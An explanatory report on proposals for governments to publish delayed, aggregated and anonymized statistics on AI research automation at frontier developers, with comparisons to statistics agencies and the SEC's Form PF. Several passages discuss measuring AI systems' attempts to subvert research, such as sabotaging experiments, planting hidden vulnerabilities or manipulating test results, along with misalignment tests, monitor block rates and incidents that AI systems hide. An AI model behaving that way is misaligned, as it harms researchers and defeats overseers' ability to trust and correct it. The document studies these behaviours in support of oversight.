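# Delayed, aggregated and anonymized public release of data on frontier AI development

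## What would be published, by whom, and why is it proposed?

Delayed, aggregated and anonymized public release is a proposal for telling the public how far AI systems have taken over the work of building better AI systems. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, would report this confidentially to a government body. After a delay, that body would publish industry-wide figures, or individual findings without the company's name, much as a statistics agency does with business surveys. The proposal has not been implemented, and different authors have contributed different parts of it.

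### What outsiders cannot see

AI research automation, often called "AI R&D automation", means using AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI systems can do any amount of this work, from suggesting hypotheses when a researcher asks to carrying out the whole cycle as a team of agents. Practice in 2026 falls between these extremes. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's researchers gave its coding agents more work of every type between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

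Acceleration is the increase in the speed of AI progress that this automation causes, and it is a separate quantity from the extent of automation. A company could automate nearly all its coding and still advance at the old pace because one task that only people can do, such as setting the research direction, holds up the rest. Chan and colleagues point out that automating that last task might then speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the measured extent of automation. Whether acceleration has begun is disputed. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's own benchmarking, which puts its recent Mythos models on a new and higher trend line, with independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI, which showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

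Much of the evidence that could settle this concerns how developers use their own models internally, including models they have not released. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with company staff, officials and academics. It found that researchers often start working with a new model before the public can. Outsiders without special access can test a model only after its release, and their tests show what the model can do but not how the company uses it. The report also describes an extreme case in which research speeds up enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate outside the company.

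Outsiders can estimate staff numbers from LinkedIn and compute (the computing work that goes into training and running models) from what companies spend, but they cannot tell in any detail what the compute was for. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that forecasters also struggle to project gains in algorithmic efficiency, especially when those gains come from unpublished techniques that companies own.

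Companies release some figures themselves. Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits at the start of 2025. But Toner and colleagues call such releases patchy and say they are likely to stay that way. Gathering the data takes work that companies have little incentive to do, some of the data is commercially sensitive, and a company may pick the numbers that support the story it tells investors. Existing legal reporting requirements do little to make up for this.

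### From company records to a published figure

One example is the share of a developer's research spending that goes on compute. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking it because it should rise as AI systems do work that salaried staff used to do.

The procedure starts with company records. Developers already account for research spending in their budgets and tax filings, so they would need to do little more than calculate this share. Other items would need new record-keeping. For instance, to count how often an AI system tried to sabotage an experiment, a company would first have to define sabotage and then build a way to detect it.

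Each company then reports its figure confidentially to a government body, which may not publish it in identifiable form. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) say that a recipient should be able to keep secrets safe, understand the reports, and act on them impartially. They add that governments would need considerable time and talent to build up this combination of abilities.

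Next, the body has to check the companies' data before combining it, because nobody reading an average can trace an error back to the company that made it. Chan and colleagues warn that a developer might understate its automation for fear of government intervention, and that two honest developers might still define the same category differently, which would make any combined figure misleading. They propose common measurement protocols and outside parties who corroborate what companies report. Kolt and colleagues would add legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and auditors whom the regulator approves.

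Aggregation combines several companies' reports into a summary statistic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers report compute shares of 50, 60, 65, 75 and 90 percent. The government body could publish the mean, 68; the median, 65; or the range, 50 to 90. These statistics differ in how well they protect the companies' data. The range reveals the exact figures of the lowest and highest companies, and the median of five numbers is always one company's figure. Only the mean here does not match any company's figure. Statistics agencies use rules and techniques called disclosure control to stop readers from working out a single respondent's data, but they do not claim that these methods protect the data completely. Every statistic that an agency derives from confidential data reveals something about those data, according to *Toward a Principled Framework for Disclosure Avoidance*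 (2025).

Some information cannot be averaged. If an AI agent inserts a hidden vulnerability into a company's code, for example, readers need an account of what happened. The body anonymizes such records by removing the name and other identifying details, then publishes each one individually. Kolt and colleagues concede that readers may still infer the developer from the evaluations it ran. This would often be easy, since there are only a handful of frontier developers.

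Finally, the body waits before publishing the data. The publication lag is the time between the end of the period a figure describes and its publication. With a lag of a year, rivals learn what the industry spent on compute last year but have to guess at this year's spending. The wait also leaves everyone else with older information. Most of the measures that Chan and colleagues propose record automation that has already happened, so any lag adds to a delay already built into the data.

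Delay, aggregation and anonymization protect different things, and a scheme can use one without the others. Delay protects a company's current plans and position, but a late figure published under the company's name still exposes its past. Aggregation hides each company's own figure. An anonymized incident report discloses the facts but protects the reputation of whoever was involved, as long as nobody guesses who it was. A mean published the week after companies submitted their reports would be aggregated but not delayed, and a rival might learn from it that the whole industry had just shifted its spending.

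METR, a private nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has already run something close to this sequence. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let METR test internal models and review non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each could approve which non-public evidence went into the public version, but had no editorial control over the rest. The assessment window closed on March 16, and METR's *Featured Research* page dates the report to May 19, about nine weeks later. METR's process differed from the proposed arrangement in important ways: the companies took part voluntarily and under their own names, they had a say over the release of their evidence, and no government body collected anything.

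### Between two alternatives

The arrangement falls between two others that are simpler to run. In one, each company publishes its figures under its own name. OpenAI did this on September 6, 2026, when it disclosed, among other things, that its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI wants the law to require it and others to track such progress publicly. Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, also ask frontier companies and industry bodies to share information on automation trends with the public. When figures are published under company names, readers can compare companies and hold each to what it said, but competitors can read the figures too.

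The other alternative is a report that only government, and perhaps selected auditors, can read. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, recommend that policymakers consider requiring standardized reports of this kind. These would cover the extent of automation, the pace of algorithmic improvement, how companies divide research spending, how they oversee their internal systems, and what incidents those systems cause. Senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic are among the co-authors, which suggests that people in the industry find detailed reporting tolerable when few people see it. The public, however, would have to take the government's word for what the reports contain. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) criticizes voluntary commitments and recent laws for already leaning towards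 private disclosure, and argues that private disclosure alone cannot create trust.

Delayed aggregates would add a public release to the confidential reporting used in the government-only model. The government would keep the details, including company names, and could act on them immediately, while the public would get a coarser version later. The public could not see which company is ahead or which one is careless, a serious loss for anyone interested mainly in accountability. The names matter less to someone who wants to know whether AI progress as a whole is speeding up.

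### Where the idea comes from

In 2021, Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark argued that governments should monitor AI development. In 2024, Kolt and colleagues, a group that included researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, proposed that the subject of a developer's information should determine who receives it. Details of development, such as the architecture, data and compute of current and upcoming training runs, would go only to government. Information about risks, harms and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers, provided those developers contribute reports too. An incident report would describe the hazardous use but omit how the company had built the model. If even that could damage the developer's reputation, the version for experts and other developers would leave out its name, but trusted government bodies would still be told which developer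 it was.

The 2024 framework therefore includes confidential reporting and anonymization, but not release to the general public. Figures on AI research automation would also mostly go only to government, since they describe how a company develops its models. Kolt and colleagues admit that it is hard to separate government-only information from what can be shared more widely, because a technique for making a model behave safely can be both a capability and a safeguard.

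Public reporting comes up in January 2026, when Toner and colleagues raise, as one option among several, a two-tier system in which companies would give detailed, sensitive information to the government and more general information to the public. Workshop participants disagreed over how much reporting should be mandatory and how much should be public. Some with government experience praised companies' willingness to share information with agencies informally. Toner and colleagues caution that strict legal duties could make companies more guarded, for example by giving their legal teams more say over what they share. They also leave open whether the public reports would name companies.

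Chan and colleagues proposed the aggregates in March 2026, in a paper that sets out fourteen measures of automation and its effects, with separate advice for companies, governments and third parties. They recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, "potentially in the form of industry-wide aggregates". They name four promising candidates: the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI systems subvert research, the distribution of compute, and the share of spending that goes on compute. They rate none of the four as low in sensitivity, which helps to explain why they recommend reporting them confidentially.

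That recommendation is a single line in a table, and it is ambiguous. It could mean that governments collect company reports and publish the totals, or equally that someone pools the figures first, the government sees only the pooled version, and nothing is published. Elsewhere, the paper supports aggregation on the grounds that figures on efficiency gains become less sensitive as an industry-wide number. It does not say whether the aggregates would be public, who would issue them, after what lag, or how many companies would have to report before a figure could appear. When Alan Chan returned to the subject in September with a larger group of co-authors, the policy advice covered reports to governments and auditors but not public aggregates.

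A limited search found no single proposal that specifies the publisher, the delay and the release rule. Toner and colleagues mention one candidate to receive the data, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that already has voluntary technical partnerships with companies. They also note that the Defense Production Act could be used to compel companies to disclose data privately to the government. No one has yet assigned the job of publishing statistics, which is separate from collecting reports.

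### What the release would have to achieve

These proposals share two aims, and the arrangement must meet both to succeed. It should inform debate about acceleration, and it should avoid giving competitors an advantage or encouraging a race, in which companies or states each give up some caution in order to be first.

The first aim is hard to achieve because new data may not settle the disagreement about acceleration. Toner and colleagues found that participants who expect rapid progress and those who expect a plateau hold different assumptions about how AI research works. One figure that would bear more directly on the disagreement is r, the returns to research effort, which Chan and colleagues focus on in their September paper. It measures whether, once AI systems do all the research, the growth in their research labour outweighs the rising difficulty of finding further improvements. If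 r is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as r stays above 1; at exactly 1 progress continues at the same rate, and below 1 it slows. The paper cites estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, based on historical data, which have central values between 1.2 and 1.9 across three subfields of AI research, with substantial uncertainty. Narrowing these estimates would require data that only the companies have, on how they divide research spending between people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI systems that do research.

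The second aim conflicts with the first. Toner and colleagues think competitive pressure already pushes developers to automate as fast as they can, even where they dislike the consequences. If published figures showed a jump across the industry, a lagging company or a rival government could conclude that it has to hurry. The data most useful for estimating r are also among those that companies guard most closely. A breakdown of compute by purpose exposes a developer's resources and research productivity, and in 2024 many frontier companies stopped disclosing even the compute used for their initial training runs. Chan and colleagues rate only two of the fourteen measures in the March paper as outright "high" in sensitivity, and one of them is the distribution of compute.

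## Which figures about AI research could be published?

Chan and colleagues draw their fourteen measures from experiments on AI systems, surveys of staff, monitoring of everyday research, and organizational records such as budgets. They rate each measure on how easily a company could collect it (feasibility) and how much the company might lose by disclosing it (sensitivity).

| Measure | What it records | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
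|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Research benchmarks | AI systems' scores on tasks such as replicating a paper or picking an idea to test | High | Low |
| 2. Human–AI comparisons | Results of people alone, AI alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| 3. Oversight drills | How often a company's monitoring catches an AI system under instructions to sabotage research | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
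| 4. Misalignment tests | Models' tendency to deceive, sabotage or cheat in research settings | High | Low to moderate |
| 5. Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| 6. Staff surveys | Researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | High | Low |
| 7. High-stakes decisions | The part AI systems play in decisions such as launching a training run | Low to moderate | High |
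| 8. Researchers' time | Share of working time that goes to each activity | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| 9. Oversight retrospectives | Share of AI-written code and analyses with defects, by level of review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 10. Subversion incidents | Number and severity of AI systems' real attempts to undermine research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 11. Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
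| 12. Distribution of compute | Compute for each stage of research and for customers | Moderate to high | High |
| 13. Capital share | Compute as a percentage of research spending | High | Moderate |
| 14. Permission lists | Actions AI systems may take with and without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

The least sensitive measures hardly need a government intermediary. Developers already publish benchmark scores and misalignment tests in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Companies have an incentive to publish strong results, but the main risk is that they leave out weak ones.

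Some of the others would make poor statistics. Permission lists are sets of rules, so they can't be averaged across companies. Headcount can be misleading because a company may keep its researchers, or even hire more, as long as some essential task still needs people, while AI systems take over the rest of the work.

Chan and colleagues name four candidates for confidential reporting to governments (rows 7, 10, 12 and 13 of the table). These need a closer look, as does compute efficiency, which suits an industry-wide figure.

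### Capital share of research spending

Capital share is the easiest of the four to collect, since it needs only ordinary accounts:

$$\text{capital share} = \frac{\text{compute costs for research and development}}{\text{total research and development spending}} \times 100$$

The total includes labour, compute and all other research costs. A rising share could mean that AI systems are replacing salaried work, but Chan and colleagues note that it could also come from larger training runs, changes in the price of compute, or waste. A fall in the price of compute can also hide automation by lowering the share. A developer that spends $9 billion on compute and $1 billion on everything else has a capital share of 90%. If compute became a third cheaper, the same computing would cost $6 billion and the share would drop to 86%, with no change in who does the research.

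They rate the measure as moderately sensitive because it reveals the basic structure of a company's spending but no techniques or capabilities. They also mention a broader version, the network-adjusted capital share, which would trace human labour back through the supply chain to measure how far AI research could sustain itself with no human labour at any stage, including chip production.

Combining several companies' shares involves a choice. Suppose company A spends $9 billion of a $10 billion research budget on compute, and company B spends $1 billion of $2 billion. Their shares are 90% and 50%, so the mean is 70%. Together, however, they spend $10 billion of $12 billion on compute, which gives a pooled share of 83%. The pooled share is a weighted mean in which each company counts in proportion to its budget:

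$$\frac{10}{12} \times 90\% + \frac{2}{12} \times 50\% \approx 83\%$$

The mean gives each company equal weight, while the pooled share weights companies by their research spending, so the two can move differently. If A doubled its budget and kept its share at 90%, the pooled share would rise to 86% even though neither company had changed how it works. If instead B raised its share from 50% to 80%, the mean would rise by 15 points, to 85%, and the pooled share by 5 points, to 88%. Readers need the mean to see whether smaller developers are following the largest one, and the pooled share to see how the industry as a whole spends its money.

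Publishing both the mean and the pooled share would help readers tell a real change from a shift in the companies' relative size, but it would also give a rival more information for deducing a single company's figure. Companies would have to provide more data for the pooled share, which requires dollar amounts rather than just percentages.

Even this measure needs common rules. A developer that buys its chips and one that rents them may record the same computing differently, and labour costs depend heavily on whether they include pay in company shares. Chan and colleagues suggest that standardized tax definitions of research and development could make companies easier to compare.

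### Distribution of compute

Capital share does not show what the compute was for, so Chan and colleagues would break down a developer's compute by seven uses: pre-training (the initial training on a very large body of data), mid-training, post-training (later training that refines the model), evaluation, experiments, internal inference, and external deployment. Internal inference means running trained models for the company's own work, including as coding and research agents.

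If AI systems were taking over research, internal inference should grow faster than the compute that serves customers. If both grow at the same rate, the company may just be getting bigger. But a more efficient model needs less compute for the same work, so internal inference could shrink while automation advances. The balance between internal and external use also depends on customers and investors. Suppose a developer uses 20 units of compute for its own agents, 40 for customers and 40 for everything else. If customer demand doubles, internal inference falls from 20% of the total to 14%, although the agents do as much research as before.

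Leaving customers out of the total avoids that distortion. Anthropic did this when it published a small part of its breakdown. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in one week of July 2026 went to safety work. For research driven by AI systems, the share was about 12%. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company considers these estimates conservative. It also considers compute an imperfect measure of safety effort, since some safety research depends more on human expertise.

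Collecting the data should take fairly little extra work, because developers already track compute closely to control costs and plan ahead. For example, they spend months planning a pre-training run and reserve hardware for it. They would still need to label each use of compute. Chan and colleagues suggest one classifier to tag jobs as staff submit them to a computing cluster and another to tag the logs of internal agents. Agreeing on the labels would be harder, since companies organize their research differently. A small trial run might count as an experiment at one company and as pre-training at another.

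This measure is sensitive partly because it reveals how much compute a company has. Publishing percentages instead of amounts would hide that, though outsiders could still approximate the amounts by multiplying the percentages by their own estimates of the company's total.

IFP, the think tank that published the report by Fist and colleagues, would go further and compare the compute used for experiments that AI systems designed with the compute used for experiments that people designed. That ratio would be a better indicator of who does the research than internal inference is, because an agent can use a lot of compute on routine work. Companies would also have to record who designed each experiment.

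### AI use in high-stakes decisions

A measure of AI's role in major decisions would cover work that, at least at OpenAI, people have so far mostly done themselves. Chan and colleagues propose surveying researchers about decisions such as whether to launch or scale up a training run, how to divide compute between teams, and whether to deploy a model. Respondents would tick what the AI system contributed: the initial options, an analysis, a draft memo, a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes, or a warning that changed the outcome. They would then rate how crucial its involvement was and describe how people oversaw it.

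A rise in this measure would suggest that automation had spread from carrying out research to deciding its direction. It would also make checking the AI system's advice more important, since a bad recommendation about a large training run does far more damage than a bug in one experiment. But the answers are subjective, and researchers may play down the AI system's role to protect their own reputations. The survey also doesn't measure whether the decisions were good. If a company relied heavily on AI advice and made bad decisions as a result, the measure would overstate how much automation was advancing its research.

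The paper is inconsistent about how feasible this measure is. It lists the measure among the most feasible starting points in its recommendations to companies, but rates its feasibility as only low to moderate in the detailed entry. Both could be right if the survey is easy to run, for instance as an extra form when managers approve a training run, but the definitions are difficult, because a company has to decide which decisions count as high-stakes before it can ask about them.

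The rating for sensitivity is "high", because the answers would reveal a company's strategy and how it makes decisions. An aggregate would have to leave most of that out. A publisher could, for example, release the percentage of training-run launches in which staff adopted an AI system's recommendation largely unchanged. This percentage would be based on few launches. If five developers each reported ten, a single launch would move the figure by two percentage points. The ratings of how crucial the AI system was would be harder to combine, because a "4 out of 5" at one company may be a "3" at another.

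### Attempts by AI systems to subvert research

A subversion incident is an attempt by an AI system to undermine real research, for example by sabotaging an experiment, inserting a hidden vulnerability into production code, or manipulating test results. Attempts count even if the company stops them. Chan and colleagues propose that companies record what the system tried to do, when and in what context, how anyone noticed, how severe the damage was or could have been, and why it happened, including a judgment about whether the system was pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. The summary figure would be the number of incidents and their severity.

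More incidents would indicate a greater need for oversight, but they could also indicate better detection or more agents at work. The count can also be too low, because it misses incidents that a system successfully hides. An industry total would therefore need to be published with at least the amount of agent work in the period, so that readers can calculate a rate, and a note of any change in how companies look for incidents.

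Anthropic's monitoring figures show how much a count of incidents depends on the definition of an incident. Mint reports that the company analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026 and that a monitor blocked about one in 47,000 before the agent could act, which comes to at least 21,000 blocked actions. A separate system, which reviews the agents' activity afterwards, flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks and passed about 50 a week to people. The count for August would be about 220 if an incident meant a transcript passed to people, 21,000 if it meant a blocked action, and 440,000 if it meant a flagged transcript. None of these is a count of subversion, since a monitor can also block actions that are only careless.

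This information takes more effort to collect than any of the other three measures singled out for governments, because a company needs monitoring that covers its agents' work and must use compute to run it. Chan and colleagues rate the measure as moderately to highly sensitive. News of an attempt could undermine confidence in a company's products, and a detailed description could show attackers where its systems are weak. A total would be much less useful to attackers than individual descriptions.

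### Compute efficiency

Compute efficiency concerns the results of developers' research, while the measures so far concern how they do it. Chan and colleagues define it as the yearly percentage reduction in the compute needed to reach a given score on a test. If a developer needs half as much compute as it did last year, the reduction is 50%, a twofold improvement in efficiency. They would prefer separate figures for training and running models.

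If AI systems are producing better algorithms faster, efficiency gains should be large and sustained. But gains can also come from better data, human ideas, or size alone, since some techniques save more compute in larger training runs. The paper cites a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. A company could therefore record a gain just by training larger models. Efficiency also doesn't measure the best achievable result, since the compute needed to score 50% could fall every year while the highest score stayed at 75%.

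The measured rate of improvement depends heavily on the test. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, an early attempt at this kind of measurement, found that the compute needed to reach one standard of image recognition halved every 17 months, an improvement of about 1.6 times a year. For translation from English to French, the transformer needed 61 times less compute than a system from three years earlier, or nearly four times less each year. If every developer picked its own test, an industry average would mix rates as different as these.

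Even with a shared test, the result depends on the method of averaging. If one developer cuts the compute it needs by half and another by three quarters, the mean reduction is 62.5%, or a 2.7-fold improvement. Averaging the twofold and fourfold improvements instead gives a threefold improvement. A publisher would have to choose one method and use it consistently.

Chan and colleagues rate feasibility as moderate to high. An accurate estimate could require a company to train extra models just for this purpose, though a rough one could come from existing runs. They rate sensitivity as low to moderate, since leading companies may want to advertise their gains while lagging ones would rather not reveal where they stand. They consider an industry-wide figure less sensitive because it doesn't show how companies rank.

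In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests a related measure of progress and publishes scores for how well the company's models predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in its internal code. The scores are given as log-perplexity, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and more recent models below 0.8. Pachocki proposes that developers use such scores to compare their models and to agree on common limits to development, but acknowledges that developers train and test their models on different data.

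The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that companies also split text into tokens differently. An average of scores that each developer calculated on its own data would therefore mean very little. Perplexity also misses most progress after pre-training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although they were released almost three years apart. OpenAI attributes most of the steep improvement in 2026 to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation.

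### What companies withhold and what they release

Chan and colleagues justify each sensitivity rating with a sentence or two of reasoning and cite no evidence of harm from past disclosures. The companies' recent behaviour gives some idea of how realistic the ratings are.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the clearest case of withholding. METR had extensive access to the company, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk but cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still describe in general terms which important evidence was missing.

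Both Anthropic and OpenAI have released figures that a cautious company might have kept to itself. Anthropic plans to regularly publish its measures of automation, oversight and compute. Pachocki admits that OpenAI's scores give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

These cases fit the pattern in the ratings that more detailed information is more sensitive. Chan and colleagues expect a summary of researchers' time to reveal less than a detailed breakdown, and a general statement of what AI systems may do to reveal less than the full list of permissions. A company may be able to publish a single percentage but not the evidence behind it. All of these disclosures named the company, so they do not show whether companies would mind less if their figures were published only as part of an industry total.

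IFP is less concerned about publication. It argues that most or all frontier companies in the United States and China probably understand the industry-level technical measures already, so publication is unlikely to change the balance between them. It makes an exception for recent breakthroughs that foreign companies do not know about. If IFP is right, some of these figures could be published with little protection. But its argument applies better to general facts about how AI systems improve than to one company's compute budget, for which IFP relies on the claim that the public interest outweighs commercial concerns.

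### Figures that cannot be added

Several developers already publish figures that appear to measure the same thing, but these figures cannot be meaningfully aggregated without common definitions.

Chan and colleagues cite Alphabet's earnings call for the last quarter of 2025 for the claim that AI generates 50% of Google's new code. Google writes code for many products besides AI models, so this figure does not measure AI research.

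Anthropic also counts code, but only code that it has merged, meaning accepted into a shared codebase. Its *When AI builds itself* puts the share of that code written by Claude at over 80% for May 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 attributed a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases to Claude. Readers cannot tell from that phrase whether the share had risen, fallen or stayed the same since May.

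Averaging Google's 50% and Anthropic's 80% would give 65%, but it is unclear what that figure would measure, because the two numbers come from different periods and cover different kinds of code. A pooled share would also require the total amount of code at each company, and the company that wrote more would count for more. Both companies would need the same rule for counting code that an AI system drafted and a person then rewrote. A share of code also does not show how fast the work is going. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

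In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a different kind of figure, the share of AI research and development that Claude "leads". It was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). As Mint explains, AI systems at AL3 "collaborate", which means they can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 they "lead", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area of its research at AL5.

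More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. The same company could therefore accurately report that AI was involved in 26% or over 90% of its research in the same month, depending on which level it used as the cutoff. If one developer reported work at AL4 and another also included AL3, their figures could differ solely because of their definitions.

Anthropic based its figures on internal records, including Slack messages. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that researchers sampled 20% of activities each week in July, and that a Claude-based agent catalogued 15,000 tasks. The researchers also compared the results with a set of tasks from January and found no increase in entirely new kinds of work for people. Automation can create such work, for example reviewing what agents have done, and an index that covered only the old tasks would miss it and overstate AI's share.

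Business Today notes that Anthropic acknowledges that developers have no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. Those risks would be greater in an industry-wide figure. If each company had its own model classify its own tasks, differences between the models' judgments would look like differences in automation. A new version of a model could also shift the index without any change in the research.

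OpenAI's best-known figure is a milestone rather than a percentage. In September 2026 the company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A company either has such a system or does not, so the only possible aggregate is the number of companies that have one, and each would apply its own test. The description overlaps with Anthropic's "leads" but does not match it, because OpenAI specifies how long the task would take a person, while Anthropic specifies how the person and the AI system divide it. Neither description can be converted into OpenAI's other figure, 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, which measures how much the agents work and not how much they achieve.

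To combine such numbers, developers would have to agree on at least what unit to use (lines of code, tasks or hours), what work to include in the total, what level of AI involvement counts, how to count mixed work, and who does the classifying. They could use Epoch AI's scale for the level of involvement, since it comes from outside the companies and one of them already uses it. For the classifying, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies hire external organizations to collect data under a standard protocol, for example by surveying researchers. The same people would then ask the same questions at every company, but each company would have to let another outsider see how its researchers work.

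## What would be copied from official statistics agencies?

A company that tells a statistics agency how much it spends on research gives it information that competitors would like to have, and gets little in return. It answers because the law lets the agency use the figure only for statistics. Many business surveys are also compulsory, but a company can meet a legal duty with late or careless answers, so agencies need its trust as well. A body that wanted honest reports from frontier developers would have to adopt the same legal limit on how it uses their data, or find a substitute.

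### The legal promise

In the United States the promise comes from the *Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002*, or CIPSEA, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*. The act covers information that an agency collects under a pledge of confidentiality and only for statistics. The agency can disclose it in identifiable form for any other use only if the respondent consents and the head of the agency approves. An official who wilfully discloses it to someone not entitled to see it commits a felony and faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both.

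In 2002 the U.S. Congress also defined the uses it was ruling out. One is any administrative, regulatory or law-enforcement use that affects a particular respondent, so a regulator can't use a company's answers to build a case against it. Another is release under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, so a rival can't get the answers that way.

Congress's stated reason for these limits was that statistics become less accurate and less complete when the public has less trust in the promise of confidentiality. Chan and colleagues have a related worry, that a developer might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. Under CIPSEA, the government could not use a developer's answer as the basis for action against that developer. But the published total could still lead to rules for the whole industry, so a developer that wanted to avoid such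 rules would still have some reason to understate.

Britain's Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 makes it a crime for staff of the official statistics authority to disclose information that identifies a person or a company, punishable by up to two years in prison. But it allows disclosure for criminal investigations. It also allows disclosure to the intelligence services in the interests of national security, which might matter a great deal to a frontier developer.

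### Statistics or supervision

One attraction of delayed release is that the government could act at once on the details it withholds from the public. Separating statistics from enforcement conflicts with this. If a statistics office learned from its survey that one developer's AI agents had sabotaged experiments, under CIPSEA it could add the case to an industry total but couldn't give the company's name to a regulator.

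One solution is to divide the questions between two bodies. A statistics office could collect data on capital share, since nobody needs to intervene when it rises. A body with the power to respond could collect data on attempts by AI systems to subvert research. The U.S. Code already requires statistics agencies to clearly distinguish data that might be used for purposes other than statistics, and to notify the public before collecting it.

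Statistics staff may also know too little about AI research to ask good questions or spot implausible answers. CIPSEA lets an agency appoint outsiders as agents for statistical work, under the same limits and penalties as its own staff. An agency could bring in AI researchers to write definitions and check companies' answers, though these researchers would need to have no ties to the companies whose figures they saw.

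### Release dates, methods and revisions

Confidentiality protects respondents, but readers also need protection from officials who might delay an embarrassing figure or change a method to make the figure look better. For the main US economic indicators, Statistical Policy Directive No. 3, issued by the White House budget office in 1985, requires agencies to announce release dates in advance and restricts comment by other officials until after the release.

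Figures on AI research automation have no such calendar. OpenAI and Anthropic each chose when to publish their September 2026 figures. If a government body did the same, readers would have to guess whether an unexpected release meant that something had happened, or a year without a release meant that nothing had. Fixing the release date a year ahead would prevent this.

Published methods let readers check whether a figure changed because the industry changed or because the agency calculated it differently. Agencies also revise early estimates, which rest on incomplete returns, as more returns arrive. With very few companies, though, a revision can reveal confidential information. In the earlier invented example, five developers had a mean compute share of 68%. If the publisher later changed this to 70%, readers could calculate that the companies' corrections totaled ten percentage points.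 If only one company had announced a change to its accounts, readers would know whose correction it was.

### Private funds: a regulator's quarterly statistics

Three US government bodies that are not statistics agencies already publish aggregates from confidential company filings. The closest to the proposed arrangement is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates advisers to hedge funds, private equity funds and other private funds. Its *Annual Staff Report Relating to the Use of Form PF Data* (2026) describes Form PF, a confidential form that registered advisers with at least $150 million in private fund assets must file. Most file once a year and report their funds' size, borrowing, use of derivatives, strategies and types of investor. Some of the largest advisers file more often and in more detail.

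The SEC has collected the data since July 2012 but took more than three years to publish any statistics from them. The first edition of *Private Funds Statistics* had more than 50 tables and figures, and most of the data in them had never been public, according to the SEC (2015). The report now comes out quarterly with over 140 tables. Staff aggregate or round the figures, and replace some with three asterisks. The data are typically at least six months old when published. The edition for the second quarter of 2025, for example, includes filings received up to January 2, 2026, about six months after the quarter ended.

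SEC staff question advisers about odd-looking figures, may remove filings that seem wrong, and revise past statistics when advisers correct their filings. A downloadable file gives the updated history and notes on method. The Office of Financial Research, part of the Treasury, publishes its own aggregates from the same form. According to its *Hedge Fund Monitor*, the office and the SEC screen for errors in different ways and publish on different dates. Two official series from the same filings can therefore disagree, and a similar disagreement between AI statistics would confuse readers.

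SEC staff also consult these filings before examining an adviser and use them to look for funds whose returns don't fit their stated strategy. Some of those reviews have led to enforcement investigations, so advisers know their answers could be used against them. Even so, SEC staff consider the data more reliable and complete than commercial databases, which contain only what funds choose to provide. The staff are judging their own agency's data, but their reasoning also applies to AI, where the public depends on whatever figures developers volunteer.

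The SEC loses some trust by using the filings for enforcement, but compulsion seems to make up for part of that loss. In 2018 the SEC announced settlements with 13 advisers that had repeatedly failed to file. Compulsion works best for items that an examiner can check against other records, such as assets or, in AI, compute spending. It would work less well for a survey on how much AI systems influenced a decision, because an examiner couldn't easily prove an answer wrong.

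### Chemicals: exact volumes or ranges

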